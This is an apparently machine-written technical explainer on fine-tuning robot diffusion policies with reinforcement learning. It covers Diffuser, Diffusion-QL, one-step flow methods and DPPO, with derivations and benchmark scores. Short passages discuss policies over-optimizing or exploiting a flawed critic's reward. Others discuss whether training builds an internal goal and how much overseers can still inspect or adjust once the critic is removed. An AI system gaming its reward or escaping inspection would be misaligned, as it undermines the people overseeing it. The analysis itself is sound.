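# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of diffusion policies: moving the objective from an external guide into the weights

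## Diffusion models that choose actions, and where their objective can sit

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The best-known ones generate images, but researchers also use them to generate movements for robots and simulated bodies. Engineers train such a control network on recorded behavior, and it learns to imitate that behavior, including its flaws. Getting it to act well requires an objective, a measure of how well an action serves the task. Engineers can put the objective in a separate model that guides the denoising as it runs. Or they can use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it produces high-scoring actions without that guidance.

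### The denoising chain

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models in 2015, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, turned the idea into a recipe that gave high-quality images. It begins with a forward process that involves no learning at all. Take a clean example x₀ and mix in a little Gaussian noise, then a little more, for T steps. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000, with the variance of the added noise rising from 0.0001 at the start to 0.02 at the end. Since Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, one can jump straight to any step t:

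xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. With the schedule above, about 0.6% of the original signal's amplitude remains at step 1000.

To train the network, one picks a clean example and a random step, adds the corresponding noise, and has the network predict that noise from the corrupted version and the step number. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. To generate something new, one draws pure noise and applies the following update from t = T down to t = 1:

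xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)) + σₜz

Here ε̂ is the network's noise prediction, αₜ is one minus the variance of the noise that the forward process added at step t, and σₜz is a small amount of fresh noise, added at every step except the last. This sequence of updates is called the denoising chain.

Predicting noise is equivalent to estimating the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data. The score points toward places where data are denser, and the predicted noise is the score with its sign flipped and its length rescaled. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) connects the two through Tweedie's formula, by which moving a noisy point along the score by the right amount gives the average of all the clean examples that could have produced it. An average of many different examples is blurry, so the chain takes small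 steps and re-estimates the score after each one. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) writes a single reverse step as a linear term plus a score term plus noise. Adding another term to this sum can change the outcome.

Flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models, learn a velocity that carries noise toward data. *FLOWRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of reinforcement learning with these models, treats the two as one family because they differ mainly in the noise schedule and the predictions of one can be converted into those of the other.

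### States, rewards and critics

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a loop in which a system in state s (such as joint angles or a camera image) takes an action a, receives a reward R(s,a) and moves to a new state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.97.

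The value Q(s,a) is the discounted reward one can expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. Averaging Q over the actions that the policy would choose gives V(s), the value of the state itself, and the difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than the policy's usual choice there. A critic is a network that estimates Q. It typically learns from the Bellman equation,

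Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Training moves the critic's estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for what comes next, so information about a distant reward works its way back to the earlier actions that led to it.

In online learning, the policy acts in the world or a simulator and the critic trains on the results. If the critic overrates an action, the policy tries it, and the worse-than-predicted result corrects the estimate. Offline learning has only a fixed dataset of past behavior, so the policy can't try the overrated action and the error can persist.

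Diffusion complicates this by adding a second time scale. Each environment step, in which the robot moves, may contain ten or a hundred denoising steps, which change nothing outside the computer.

### From whole trajectories to the next few actions

Much of this work starts from Diffuser, which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). Diffuser models trajectories by arranging a stretch of future states and actions as a single array and learning to denoise the whole array at once. Each sample is therefore a plan of where the body will go and what it will do to get there. This training uses no rewards. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) describe the result as a reward-agnostic prior over trajectories, meaning that it models typical behavior without reference to a goal.

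The objective comes from a second network, usually written J, which Janner and colleagues train separately to predict a trajectory's total reward. J must handle noisy trajectories because it is applied during denoising. At each denoising step, the trajectory model proposes a mean for the slightly cleaner plan. The program computes the gradient of J at that mean, shifts the mean slightly toward higher predicted reward, and then adds fresh noise. It also overwrites the plan's first state with the robot's current state. When denoising ends, the robot executes the first action, discards the rest of the plan, and plans again from the new state.

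Guidance changes each denoising step at sampling time so that samples score higher on some objective. The guidance weight sets the size of the change. In Diffuser, the objective is external because J is a separate network with its own weights. With a different J, the same trajectory model can be used for a different task without retraining. Some tasks don't need J. To plan a path to a given place, one fixes the first and last states of the plan, and denoising fills in the states between them.

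Planning this way is slow because the chain has to generate future states as well as actions, and the robot uses only one of those actions. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) dropped the states from the output. Their network takes the latest observations as input and denoises only a short chunk of future actions. The robot carries out part of the chunk, takes new observations and generates another chunk. They trained with 100 denoising steps but ran the robot with 10, which cut the delay to a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card. Their method beat earlier imitation methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 manipulation tasks.

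Much of the appeal of a diffusion policy is that it can learn more than one way to do a task. In one task, a robot pushing a T-shaped block can go around it to the left or right. A network that outputs the average of the demonstrated actions would send the robot toward the middle. The diffusion policy learned both routes and committed to one in each attempt. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) still builds on the same update over action chunks.

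The change also removes the predicted future from each sample. With Diffuser, a person can look at that prediction before the robot moves. A diffusion policy's sample contains only actions, so weighing their consequences explicitly requires a critic that takes both the state and the proposed action as input.

### How far to follow the critic

Always taking the action that the critic scores highest is a bad idea, particularly offline, where the critic has seen only some of the possible actions and may be wildly wrong about the others. The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to a reference policy ν and to charge it for straying. Gao and colleagues organize their taxonomy around one such objective:

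maximize E[Q(s,a)] − λ · KL(π‖ν)

The expectation is over actions sampled from π. The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖ν), which is the average of log(π(a|s)/ν(a|s)) over the same actions. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In offline work, ν is usually a policy trained to imitate the dataset. It can also be the previous version of the policy, which keeps each update small, or a uniform distribution, in which case the penalty rewards randomness.

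This objective has an exact solution, and the proof takes a few lines. Write out the divergence and collect everything under one logarithm:

E[Q] − λ · KL(π‖ν) = −λ · E[log( π(a|s) / (ν(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/λ)) )]

The denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Let Z(s) be its sum over all actions, divide by it, and call the result π⋆:

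π⋆(a|s) = ν(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Z(s)

The objective then becomes

λ · log Z(s) − λ · KL(π‖π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the unique maximum. This policy, commonly called the tilted distribution, is the reference policy with every action reweighted by its exponentiated value. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof for whole trajectories and traces it to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022), which made the argument for language models. The proof holds Q fixed, but in practice the value of an action depends on what the policy does next, so many algorithms alternate between updating the critic and the policy.

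An example with two actions shows how strong the tilt is. Suppose the reference policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and B is worth 1 more than A. With λ = 0.5, the tilt multiplies B's weight by exp(1/0.5) = exp(2), about 7.39, raising it from 0.2 to 1.48 while A's stays at 0.8. After normalizing, the probability of B is 1.48/2.28, or about 0.65. Halving λ to 0.25 raises the multiplier to exp(4), about 54.6, and the probability of B to about 0.93.

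At λ = 0.5, the optimum still gives A, the worse action, about a third of the probability, because always choosing B would incur a large penalty for departing from the reference policy. If A has reward 0 and B has reward 1, the reference policy scores 0.2 on the objective and the tilted distribution scores 0.41. Always choosing B gets the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.5 · log 5, about 0.80, so it scores 0.195, slightly less than the reference policy.

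The exponential can also amplify the critic's errors. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero however highly the critic rates it, but an action that it takes very rarely has much less protection. Suppose the reference policy chooses some action C once in ten thousand times, and the critic overrates C by 5 while rating everything else 0. At λ = 0.5 the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and C ends up with 69% of the probability. Lai and colleagues warn more generally that with a small penalty the policy moves far from its reference, loses diversity and becomes prone to exploiting flaws in the reward. A large penalty avoids these problems but improves the policy little.

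### Reaching the target with a guide, or by training

One can aim at the tilted distribution without touching the policy's weights. Take the logarithm of π⋆ and differentiate with respect to the action. The normalizer Z(s) drops out, and what remains is

∇ log π⋆(a|s) = ∇ log ν(a|s) + ∇Q(s,a)/λ

The first term on the right is the score the diffusion policy already supplies. The second is the critic's gradient, so guidance with a weight of 1/λ seems correct.

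This guidance is only approximately right, because the identity holds for clean actions and the chain spends nearly all its time on noisy ones. Gao and colleagues show that the correct term for a noisy action is the gradient of the logarithm of the average of exp(Q/λ) over all the clean actions it might still become. For example, a half-denoised action may lie between going left around an obstacle and going right. The critic scores that midpoint as hitting the obstacle, even though the chain will end on one side or the other. Lai and colleagues prove that standard guided sampling generally misses the tilted distribution, even with a perfect score and exact numerical integration. A guide therefore pushes in a sensible direction, but its weight controls the result only roughly.

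Best-of-N selection is cruder and needs no gradients. The program draws N actions from the reference policy, scores them with the critic and executes the highest-scoring one. In the two-action example, B is chosen whenever it is among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8ᴺ. That is 67% of the time with five candidates and 93% with twelve, close to the results for λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25. With ten denoising steps per action, choosing among twelve candidates takes 120 evaluations of the policy network, compared with ten for a single sample, plus the calls to the critic.

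The alternative is amortization, which means doing the optimization during training so that the trained network gives the result directly. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), which concerns diffusion models in general, describes its method as amortizing test-time search into the model's parameters. Several methods do this for policies. Diffusion-QL trains the policy on a critic's gradient, DPPO applies policy gradients to each denoising step, and QIPO weights the training examples by their value, whereas its predecessor QGPO guided the sampling. After such training, a single pass through the denoising chain samples an action from approximately the tilted distribution, and the critic can be deleted.

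Putting the objective in the weights and leaving it in an external guide are interchangeable as far as the ideal target goes. Nuti and colleagues point out that successful behavior can come from either an expert diffusion model trained on optimal trajectories or a base model steered by a reward function, and they take this as a reason to think that comparing the expert and base models would reveal the reward. How close fine-tuning gets to the ideal target is an empirical matter. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* reports that existing fine-tuning methods tend to over-optimize the reward, and it attributes this partly to a form of the objective that favors a few high-scoring outputs over the full spread.

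An external guide and fine-tuned weights can produce the same actions, but moving the objective into the weights may change what kind of system the policy is. Before fine-tuning, the policy predicts what the demonstrators would do. Afterward, it favors actions because of their consequences, as estimated during training by a critic that is no longer present. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is about language models, discusses a Bayesian reading of the tilted distribution, in which the reference model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and training with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update. On that reading, the fine-tuned policy is still a predictor, conditioned on different evidence. A more worrying possibility is that training has built an internal goal, represented inside the network, that selects actions for their expected outcomes. We can't determine from the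 equation for π⋆ whether fine-tuning has turned a steerable predictor into an agent with its own goal, because the equation describes which actions come out and not the computation that produces them.

The other issue is practical: how much inspection and control overseers can recover once the separate critic is gone. While the objective is external, they can read the critic's score for any action, lower the guidance weight, swap in another critic, or set the weight to zero to get the imitator back. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models need costly retraining whenever the reward changes, while methods that act at sampling time adapt without it. Some adjustment is still possible without retraining, however. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) shows that a weighted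 average of outputs at sampling time has the same effect as changing the KL coefficient after training. This adjusts how strongly the trained objective acts but does not establish what that objective is.

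## Diffusion-QL: training a policy on a critic's gradient

Diffusion-QL is a standard method for training a diffusion policy to produce actions that a critic scores highly, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) introduced it for offline learning. The policy is a small network (three layers of 256 units) that takes a state, a noisy action and a step number and predicts the noise. It generates each action from pure noise in N = 5 denoising steps. Because there are so few steps, the forward process adds much more noise at each one than in thousand-step image models, with a variance of about 0.20 at the first step and 0.84 at the fifth, compared with at most 0.02 per step in those models.

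### The two terms of the loss

Training adjusts the policy's weights θ to minimize

L(θ) = L_d(θ) − α · E[Q(s,a⁰)]

The first term, L_d, is the usual noise-prediction error on the dataset's actions. Training on it alone would produce an ordinary imitation policy. For the second term, the program takes a state from the dataset, runs the policy's own denoising chain from pure noise to a finished action a⁰, and scores that action with the critic. The minus sign means a higher score lowers the loss.

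The coefficient α sets how much imitation error the policy may accept in exchange for value. A fixed α would not carry over between tasks, because Q might be in the hundreds in one task and below 1 in another. Wang and colleagues therefore set

α = η / E|Q(s,a)|,

with the average taken over dataset actions and treated as a constant when computing gradients. If η is 1 and a typical value is 200, then α is 0.005, and an action worth 2 more than another lowers the loss by 0.01. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies Q by ten and divides α by ten, so the balance stays the same. The remaining number, η, is chosen by hand. Wang and colleagues used 1 for locomotion, between 0.5 and 4.5 for mazes, and only 0.005 for a simulated kitchen, where they judged that the policy had to stay very close to the demonstrations.

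The critic scores only the finished action, but the weights act at every step of the chain. To connect the two, the program holds fixed the random noise that it drew along the way. The finished action is then an ordinary differentiable function of the weights, and the chain rule gives

∂Q/∂θ = ∂Q/∂a⁰ · Σᵢ (∂a⁰/∂aⁱ⁻¹) · (∂aⁱ⁻¹/∂θ), with i running from 1 to 5.

The first factor is the critic's gradient, the direction in which to move the action to raise its value. The last factor inside the sum is the direct effect of the weights at step i, and the factor before it carries that effect through the remaining steps to the finished action. The program has to store the intermediate results of all five network calls and work backward through them, so the critic's gradient changes how the network handles nearly pure noise as well as how it finishes an action.

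The critic learns alongside the policy. For each recorded transition, the program samples an action a′ for the next state and computes the target

y = r + γ · min(Q₁′(s′,a′), Q₂′(s′,a′)).

Two critics start from different weights, and Q₁′ and Q₂′ are slowly updated copies of them. A slowly updated copy of the policy supplies a′, and both critics train toward y. Using the lower estimate counters overestimation, since training the policy to score highly pushes it toward actions that a critic overestimates. With two critics, an overestimate enters the target only if both overestimate the same action.

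### How imitation restrains the critic

The critic's gradient can easily push the policy toward actions outside the data, where the critic's estimates are unreliable. The imitation loss, L_d, counteracts this by training the network to recover recorded actions from noisy versions of them. Both terms act on the same weights, so a change that moves samples far from the data tends to worsen the noise predictions and raise L_d. The method needs neither a separate reference policy nor the probability of an action, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model.

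This restraint differs from the previous section's KL penalty, KL(π‖ν). The diffusion loss is a simplified bound on how improbable the policy makes the recorded actions, so it corresponds roughly to KL(ν‖π), which reverses the order of the two policies. The order matters most for actions missing from the data. Suppose the demonstrators never took action C, and the critic wrongly rates it 5 and everything else 0. Under KL(π‖ν), the optimal policy still never takes C. Under KL(ν‖π) with λ = 0.5, giving C probability c raises the expected rating by 5c and adds a penalty of only −0.5 · log(1 − c), so the optimum is c = 0.9. A real network won't follow this idealized calculation exactly, but it shows that an imitation loss can fail to keep a policy away from actions the critic badly overrates.

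Diffusion-QL applies the critic's gradient during training, so the effect stays in the weights, whereas Diffuser applies its guidance every time it makes a plan. One advantage of Diffusion-QL is that the critic only has to evaluate finished actions, not noisy ones. The disadvantage is that changing η means training again. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead kept a separate guide and trained it to be accurate on noisy actions.

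### Four clusters of actions

Wang and colleagues illustrated the method on a bandit, a problem with a single decision and no later states. Each action is a point in a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. The dataset holds 10,000 actions in four tight, equally common clusters at the top, right, bottom and left. The rewards are noisy but highest on average in the bottom cluster.

Without rewards, a diffusion model with 50 steps reproduced all four clusters, while a Gaussian policy fitted one broad distribution that peaked in the empty middle. When Wang and colleagues added rewards, the same error affected TD3+BC, an earlier method that also adds an imitation loss to a critic's score. Its imitation term held it in the region without data, so it could not settle on the best cluster. Diffusion-QL converged on the bottom cluster. A mixture of Gaussians could imitate the data well enough,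 but after training with rewards it still placed some actions in the worse clusters.

The imitation loss kept the policy's actions in a region that the data covered, but it did not preserve the demonstrators' proportions, since three quarters of the recorded actions lie outside the bottom cluster. With a short chain (N = 2), a few actions still landed near regions without data, while at N = 50 the policy stayed where the data were.

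### Benchmark scores and what they compare

D4RL is a collection of offline datasets for simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On its nine locomotion datasets, which involve learning to run or hop, Diffusion-QL averaged 88.0, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser and 51.9 for plain imitation. In six mazes where the only reward comes at the goal, Diffusion-QL averaged 69.6, the best earlier method 63.0, and imitation 16.7. Diffusion-QL had the highest score on 17 of 20 datasets, including those for hand-manipulation and kitchen tasks in the total.

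Wang and colleagues' ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of moving guidance into training than the comparison with Diffuser does, because Diffuser also generates whole trajectories and uses a different kind of reward model. On three datasets that mix mediocre and expert behavior, a diffusion policy trained only to imitate averaged 85.9, and adding the critic term raised this to 106.9. When they added the same term to a conditional variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative model, the average fell from 79.9 to 76.6. The critic's gradient therefore helped only when the underlying model could represent the data well.

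They also tried training the diffusion model only to imitate and, as in the earlier method BCQ, using a second network to shift its actions, within limits, toward higher values. That version averaged 106.0, almost the same as Diffusion-QL, and did better on one of the three datasets. Most of the gain from the critic therefore didn't require putting the objective into the diffusion model's weights.

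*Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) reports less favorable results for the restraint. Its algorithm applies the critic's gradient to noisy actions and weakens it as the noise disappears. In one ablation, the researchers applied the gradient to finished actions instead, as Diffusion-QL does, with the other settings unchanged. The score fell from 96.8 to 8.4 on one walking dataset and from 99.1 to 1.8 on one running dataset. They attribute such failures to actions outside the data. The change did little harm on some other datasets, and on one it raised the score from 59.1 to 71.9. Diffusion-QL itself scores 87.0 on the same walking dataset, so the approach can work there. Its success there probably depends on the rest of the method, such as the choice of η and the cautious pair of critics.

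That recipe also includes choosing when to stop training. Wang and colleagues saved snapshots during training and reported results for the one with the second- or third-lowest imitation loss. This requires no trials in the environment, but it uses the imitation loss a second time, to reject policies that have drifted too far from the data. When they instead chose snapshots by performance in the simulator, the locomotion average rose to 89.3 and the maze average rose from 69.6 to 75.4.

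Gao and colleagues removed this advantage in their 2026 re-run by scoring the final policy of each training run. Diffusion-QL's nine locomotion scores then average about 85.9. More than half of the drop from the original average comes from one hopping dataset, where the score fell from 90.5 to 80.4 and varied widely between runs. In the same table, IDQL, which trains the policy only to imitate and applies best-of-N selection, averages about 82.1. BDPO, a later method that trains the objective into the policy, averages about 95.2. The IDQL scores come from its own paper rather than the re-run, and BDPO appears to share its first author with the re-run. Even so, the result suggests that the choice of snapshot raised Diffusion-QL's original score only a little, and that later training methods have improved on it considerably.

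### Avoiding the long backward pass

Backpropagating through the whole denoising chain is slow. In *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, Nguyen and Yoo (2025) found that a million training steps of Diffusion-QL took 11.7 hours with five denoising steps and 49.5 hours with fifty. Backpropagating through the chain may also make learning worse. Gao and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps in three online methods. DACER, which sends the critic's gradient through the chain as Diffusion-QL does, performed worse beyond five steps. The other two methods, which do not, improved with more steps.

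EDP, which Bingyi Kang and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the chain with a one-step estimate during policy training. The program takes a recorded action, adds noise up to a random step i, and has the network predict that noise. It then removes all of the predicted noise at once:

â⁰ = (aⁱ − √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · ε̂(aⁱ,s,i)) / √ᾱᵢ

The critic scores â⁰, and its gradient passes back through a single network call. But â⁰ is an average over the possible clean actions. When there is a lot of noise, it can fall between two good ones, and the critic then scores an action the policy would never take. Gao and colleagues therefore describe EDP's objective as efficient but biased. EDP still runs a full denoising chain to choose an action. *CleanDiffuser* (2024), which presents a software library for these methods, gives EDP 15 sampling steps and Diffusion-QL 5, and describes their performance as close.

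BDPO avoids the averaging by extending the critic to unfinished actions. Its value Q(s,a,t) estimates how good a partly denoised action at denoising step t will be once the chain finishes. Training can then improve one denoising step at a time, backpropagating through only that step. BDPO also replaces the imitation loss with a KL penalty at every step, taken in the usual order, KL(policy ‖ reference). Each step draws from a Gaussian, so if the policy and its reference use the same variance, the divergence at that step is the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by twice the variance. The expected divergences along the chain add up to at least the divergence between the final action distributions, so keeping the total small keeps the policy's behavior close to the reference.

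In 2025, Seohong Park, Qiyang Li and Sergey Levine introduced FQL, which instead trains two policies. The first is a flow-matching model that learns only to imitate and needs several steps to produce an action. The second is a student that produces an action in one step. It learns to match the flow model's output for the same starting noise while also raising the critic's score. The critic's gradient never reaches the flow model, so the student's weights hold the objective and the flow model remains an unmodified reference policy. Training still has to run the slower flow model repeatedly to generate the student's targets.

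One-step flow Q-learning (OFQL) drops the teacher. Nguyen and Yoo explain that an ordinary flow model can't take one large step accurately because its starting input is pure noise, which carries no information about which action the chain will end on. The best velocity it can learn there points toward the average action. If half the demonstrations use action −1 and half use +1, a single full-length step lands on 0, whatever the noise. OFQL's network instead learns the average velocity over the whole path from noise to action. Subtracting that average from the starting noise gives the correct action even if the path curves. In this example, the result is −1 or +1, depending on the noise. The loss has the same form as in Diffusion-QL, an imitation term minus α times the critic's score.

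OFQL finished a million training steps in 6.3 hours and could produce about 846 actions per second, compared with 239 for five-step Diffusion-QL. Nguyen and Yoo report these average D4RL scores:

| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Mazes (4) | Kitchen (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL | 87.9 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| EDP | 82.4 | 50.2 | 45.5 |
| FQL | 79.2 | 79.0 | 53.1 |
| OFQL | 92.5 | 84.6 | 67.0 |

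The Diffusion-QL scores are the originally reported ones, from selected snapshots. Both one-step methods do much better than Diffusion-QL in the mazes, where rewards are rare. Nguyen and Yoo suggest this may be because they avoid the long backward pass, though FQL's weaker results elsewhere show that a one-step policy can also hurt performance. Diffusion-QL did poorly when Nguyen and Yoo trained it normally and then forced it to act in one step, with its locomotion average falling to 11.6.

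### The critic after training

Wang and colleagues present the output of a single denoising chain as the action to execute, and their paper does not mention choosing among several. *Diffusion Actor-Critic*, however, lists Diffusion-QL as sampling 50 actions per decision for a critic to choose among, compared with 128 for IDQL and 10 for its own algorithm.

On this account, the objective has moved only partly into the weights, because training makes good actions more likely but an external critic still picks the one to execute. Later work continues this practice. *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes sampling 50 to 200 actions from a trained diffusion policy and drawing one with probability proportional to exp(Q). *Diffusion Actor-Critic* found that on hopping tasks, sampling more than ten candidate actions brought little further benefit, while sampling very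 few hurt performance.

Drawing in proportion to exp(Q) in effect applies the objective a second time. With enough candidates, it turns a policy π into one proportional to π(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)). In the earlier example, the reference policy chooses the better action B with probability 0.2, and B is worth 1 more than A. Training to the tilted distribution at λ = 0.5 raises the probability of B to 0.65, and selection at test time raises it again to about 0.83. Deleting the critic after training would leave the 0.65 policy, even if all the published scores were obtained with test-time selection.

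Test-time selection also changes what the comparison with IDQL measures. If both methods let a critic choose among many candidates, the difference between their scores reflects what training adds to selection, along with any differences between their critics. Diffusion-QL scores about 4 points higher on locomotion. In the six mazes, IDQL averages 79.1 to Diffusion-QL's 69.6 in the published scores collected in *Diffusion Actor-Critic*, although Nguyen and Yoo list much lower maze scores for IDQL that would reverse the order. The newer results may have the same ambiguity, because Nguyen and Yoo use Diffusion-QL's procedure for acting, and Gao and colleagues note that researchers increasingly use best-of-N selection when evaluating trained diffusion policies. Scoring single samples, without a critic's selection, would measure how much of the objective is in the weights.

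## DPPO: policy gradients applied to each denoising step

Diffusion-QL moves each action along a critic's gradient, so errors in the critic become errors in the policy. Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that does not use that gradient in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*. The method, DPPO, runs a diffusion policy trained to imitate demonstrations in a simulator. It then makes denoising steps more likely if they led to better-than-expected rewards and less likely if they led to worse ones. DDPO had already applied the same idea to image models.

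### The missing likelihood

Policy gradient methods rest on an identity for the gradient of the expected reward J. Leaving out the sum over time and the discounting, it is

∇J = E[A(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s)]

The policy acts, the algorithm estimates the advantage A of each action, and the update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so a signal of success or failure is enough. But the algorithm needs log π(a|s), the log-probability of the action under the policy.

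For a Gaussian policy, whose network outputs a mean and a spread, that takes one line of arithmetic. A diffusion policy can reach the same finished action a⁰ along infinitely many denoising paths, and the probability of the action is an integral over all of them:

π(a⁰|s) = ∫ p(aᴷ) · Πₖ π(aᵏ|aᵏ⁺¹,s) da¹ … daᴷ, with k running from 0 to K − 1

For a seven-joint arm whose policy generates eight actions at a time in 20 denoising steps, the integral has 1,120 dimensions, and there is no practical way to compute it exactly.

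DPPO uses the probability of the path instead. The program generated the path itself, so it has a record of every intermediate action. Each step draws from a Gaussian with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives

log π(aᵏ|aᵏ⁺¹,s) = −‖aᵏ − μ(aᵏ⁺¹,s)‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The log-probability of the path is the sum of these terms, apart from the starting noise, which does not depend on the weights. The substitution leaves the gradient correct, because the reward depends on the path only through the action at its end. If one writes the expected reward as an average over paths and differentiates, the result is

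∇ ∫ p(path) · R(a⁰) = E[R(a⁰) · Σₖ ∇ log π(aᵏ|aᵏ⁺¹,s)]

The drawback is a noisier gradient estimate, because the update also responds to random variation in the denoising path that made no difference to the action. Earlier researchers had derived a similar gradient for diffusion policies and conjectured that it would be too noisy to be useful. Ren and colleagues found that it worked well when the policy had already learned from demonstrations.

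### One decision process inside another

Formally, DPPO treats every denoising step as a decision in its own right and nests these decisions inside the robot's ordinary ones:

| | Robot's decisions | Denoising decisions |
|---|---|---|
| State | sₜ | sₜ and the partly denoised action aₜᵏ⁺¹ |
| Action | the finished chunk aₜ⁰ | the slightly cleaner action aₜᵏ |
| Reward | R(sₜ,aₜ⁰) | 0 while k > 0, then R(sₜ,aₜ⁰) at k = 0 |
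| Next state | sₜ₊₁ | sₜ and aₜᵏ while k > 0; after k = 0, sₜ₊₁ and fresh noise |

While k is above 0, the output of each denoising step becomes part of the next state. At k = 0, the robot executes the chunk and receives a reward. The environment then supplies a new situation and a new sample of pure noise. An episode of 100 chunks with 20 denoising steps each becomes a sequence of 2,000 decisions, and only every twentieth decision can receive a reward.

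Since each of these decisions is Gaussian, Ren and colleagues could apply Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience and takes several gradient steps on it, while limiting how much the policy gains from moving away from the version that collected the data. For each recorded denoising step, let ρ be the probability of that step under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. PPO maximizes

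E[min(ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â)]

where Â is the estimated advantage and clip holds ρ between the two limits. Take Â = 2 and ε = 0.1. Raising ρ from 1 to 1.1 raises the objective from 2 to 2.2, and raising it further gains nothing, so the gradient vanishes. With Â = −2, the gain stops once ρ has fallen to 0.9. If ρ has instead risen to 1.3, the minimum picks the unclipped value of −2.6, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

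DPPO was sensitive to ε. Ren and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for each task and kept the largest value that clipped 10% to 20% of the samples. In manipulation tasks, they made ε ten times smaller for the noisiest denoising step than for the last one.

### Assigning credit along the chain

The advantage for a denoising step is

Âₖ = γ_denoise^k · (r̄ − V(s))

Here r̄ is the discounted reward that the robot collected from that decision onward, and V(s) is a learned estimate of the state's value. The implementation blends observed rewards with V's predictions to reduce noise. All the denoising steps that produce one action share the same difference r̄ − V(s), and the factor in front gives less weight to the noisier steps. With γ_denoise = 0.8, the last step has a weight of 1 and the step nine places earlier about 0.13. In Ren and colleagues' tests, 0.8 sped up learning on two locomotion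 tasks and 0.5 slowed it down, while the choice made little difference on manipulation tasks.

V depends only on the robot's state. Ren and colleagues also tried estimators that take the action into account, as Diffusion-QL's critic does. These did better on a simple hopping task but worse on a running task and two manipulation tasks, probably because the value of a long, random chunk of actions is hard to learn. DPPO therefore has no action critic to keep or delete after training. V estimates how promising a state is, so it can't rank candidate actions within that state, and DPPO's scores can't benefit from the kind of test-time selection that complicates Diffusion-QL's results.

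DPPO also has no penalty for moving away from the demonstrations. Ren and colleagues left out the usual one because they found that behavior stayed natural without it. Gao and colleagues classify DPPO among the methods whose reference policy is the previous version of the policy. In the idealized form of that scheme, each round tilts the result of the last one, so the tilts compound. In the earlier two-action example with λ = 0.5, the first round raises the probability of the better action, B, from 0.2 to 0.65, the second to 0.93 and the third to 0.99. With the imitator as a fixed reference, B would have stayed at 0.65. How far DPPO's policy ends up from the imitator therefore depends largely on how long training runs and which actions the policy happens to sample.

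DPPO also needed a different noise schedule. Ordinary diffusion sampling adds almost no noise in its final steps, with a standard deviation of around 0.0001, which leaves the policy little room to explore. It also makes small updates change the log-likelihoods enormously. If a sampled action sits at the old mean and an update moves the mean by 0.01, its log-probability falls by 5,000 at a standard deviation of 0.0001, but by only 0.005 at 0.1. Ren and colleagues therefore set a minimum standard deviation of 0.1 when computing likelihoods and between 0.01 and 0.1 when sampling. On one assembly task, training collapsed when the sampling minimum was below 0.1.

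### A frozen copy and a trained copy

DPPO can fine-tune only the last K′ denoising steps instead of the whole chain. Ren and colleagues copy the pretrained network and freeze the original, which runs the early, noisy steps. They train the copy, which runs the last K′ steps. On the Robomimic manipulation tasks with low-dimensional state input (positions and joint angles instead of images), they pretrained with 20 denoising steps and fine-tuned the last 10. Fine-tuning only three steps could slow learning and lower the final success rate, and ten gave the best efficiency overall. GPU memory use grows in proportion to K′.

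In this arrangement, the frozen network turns pure noise into a rough action without any influence from the reward, and the trained network finishes denoising it. Because one network handles every noise level, an engineer can still recover the pretrained policy by running the frozen copy for all 20 steps. The engineer can also give both copies the same half-denoised action and measure how their predictions differ.

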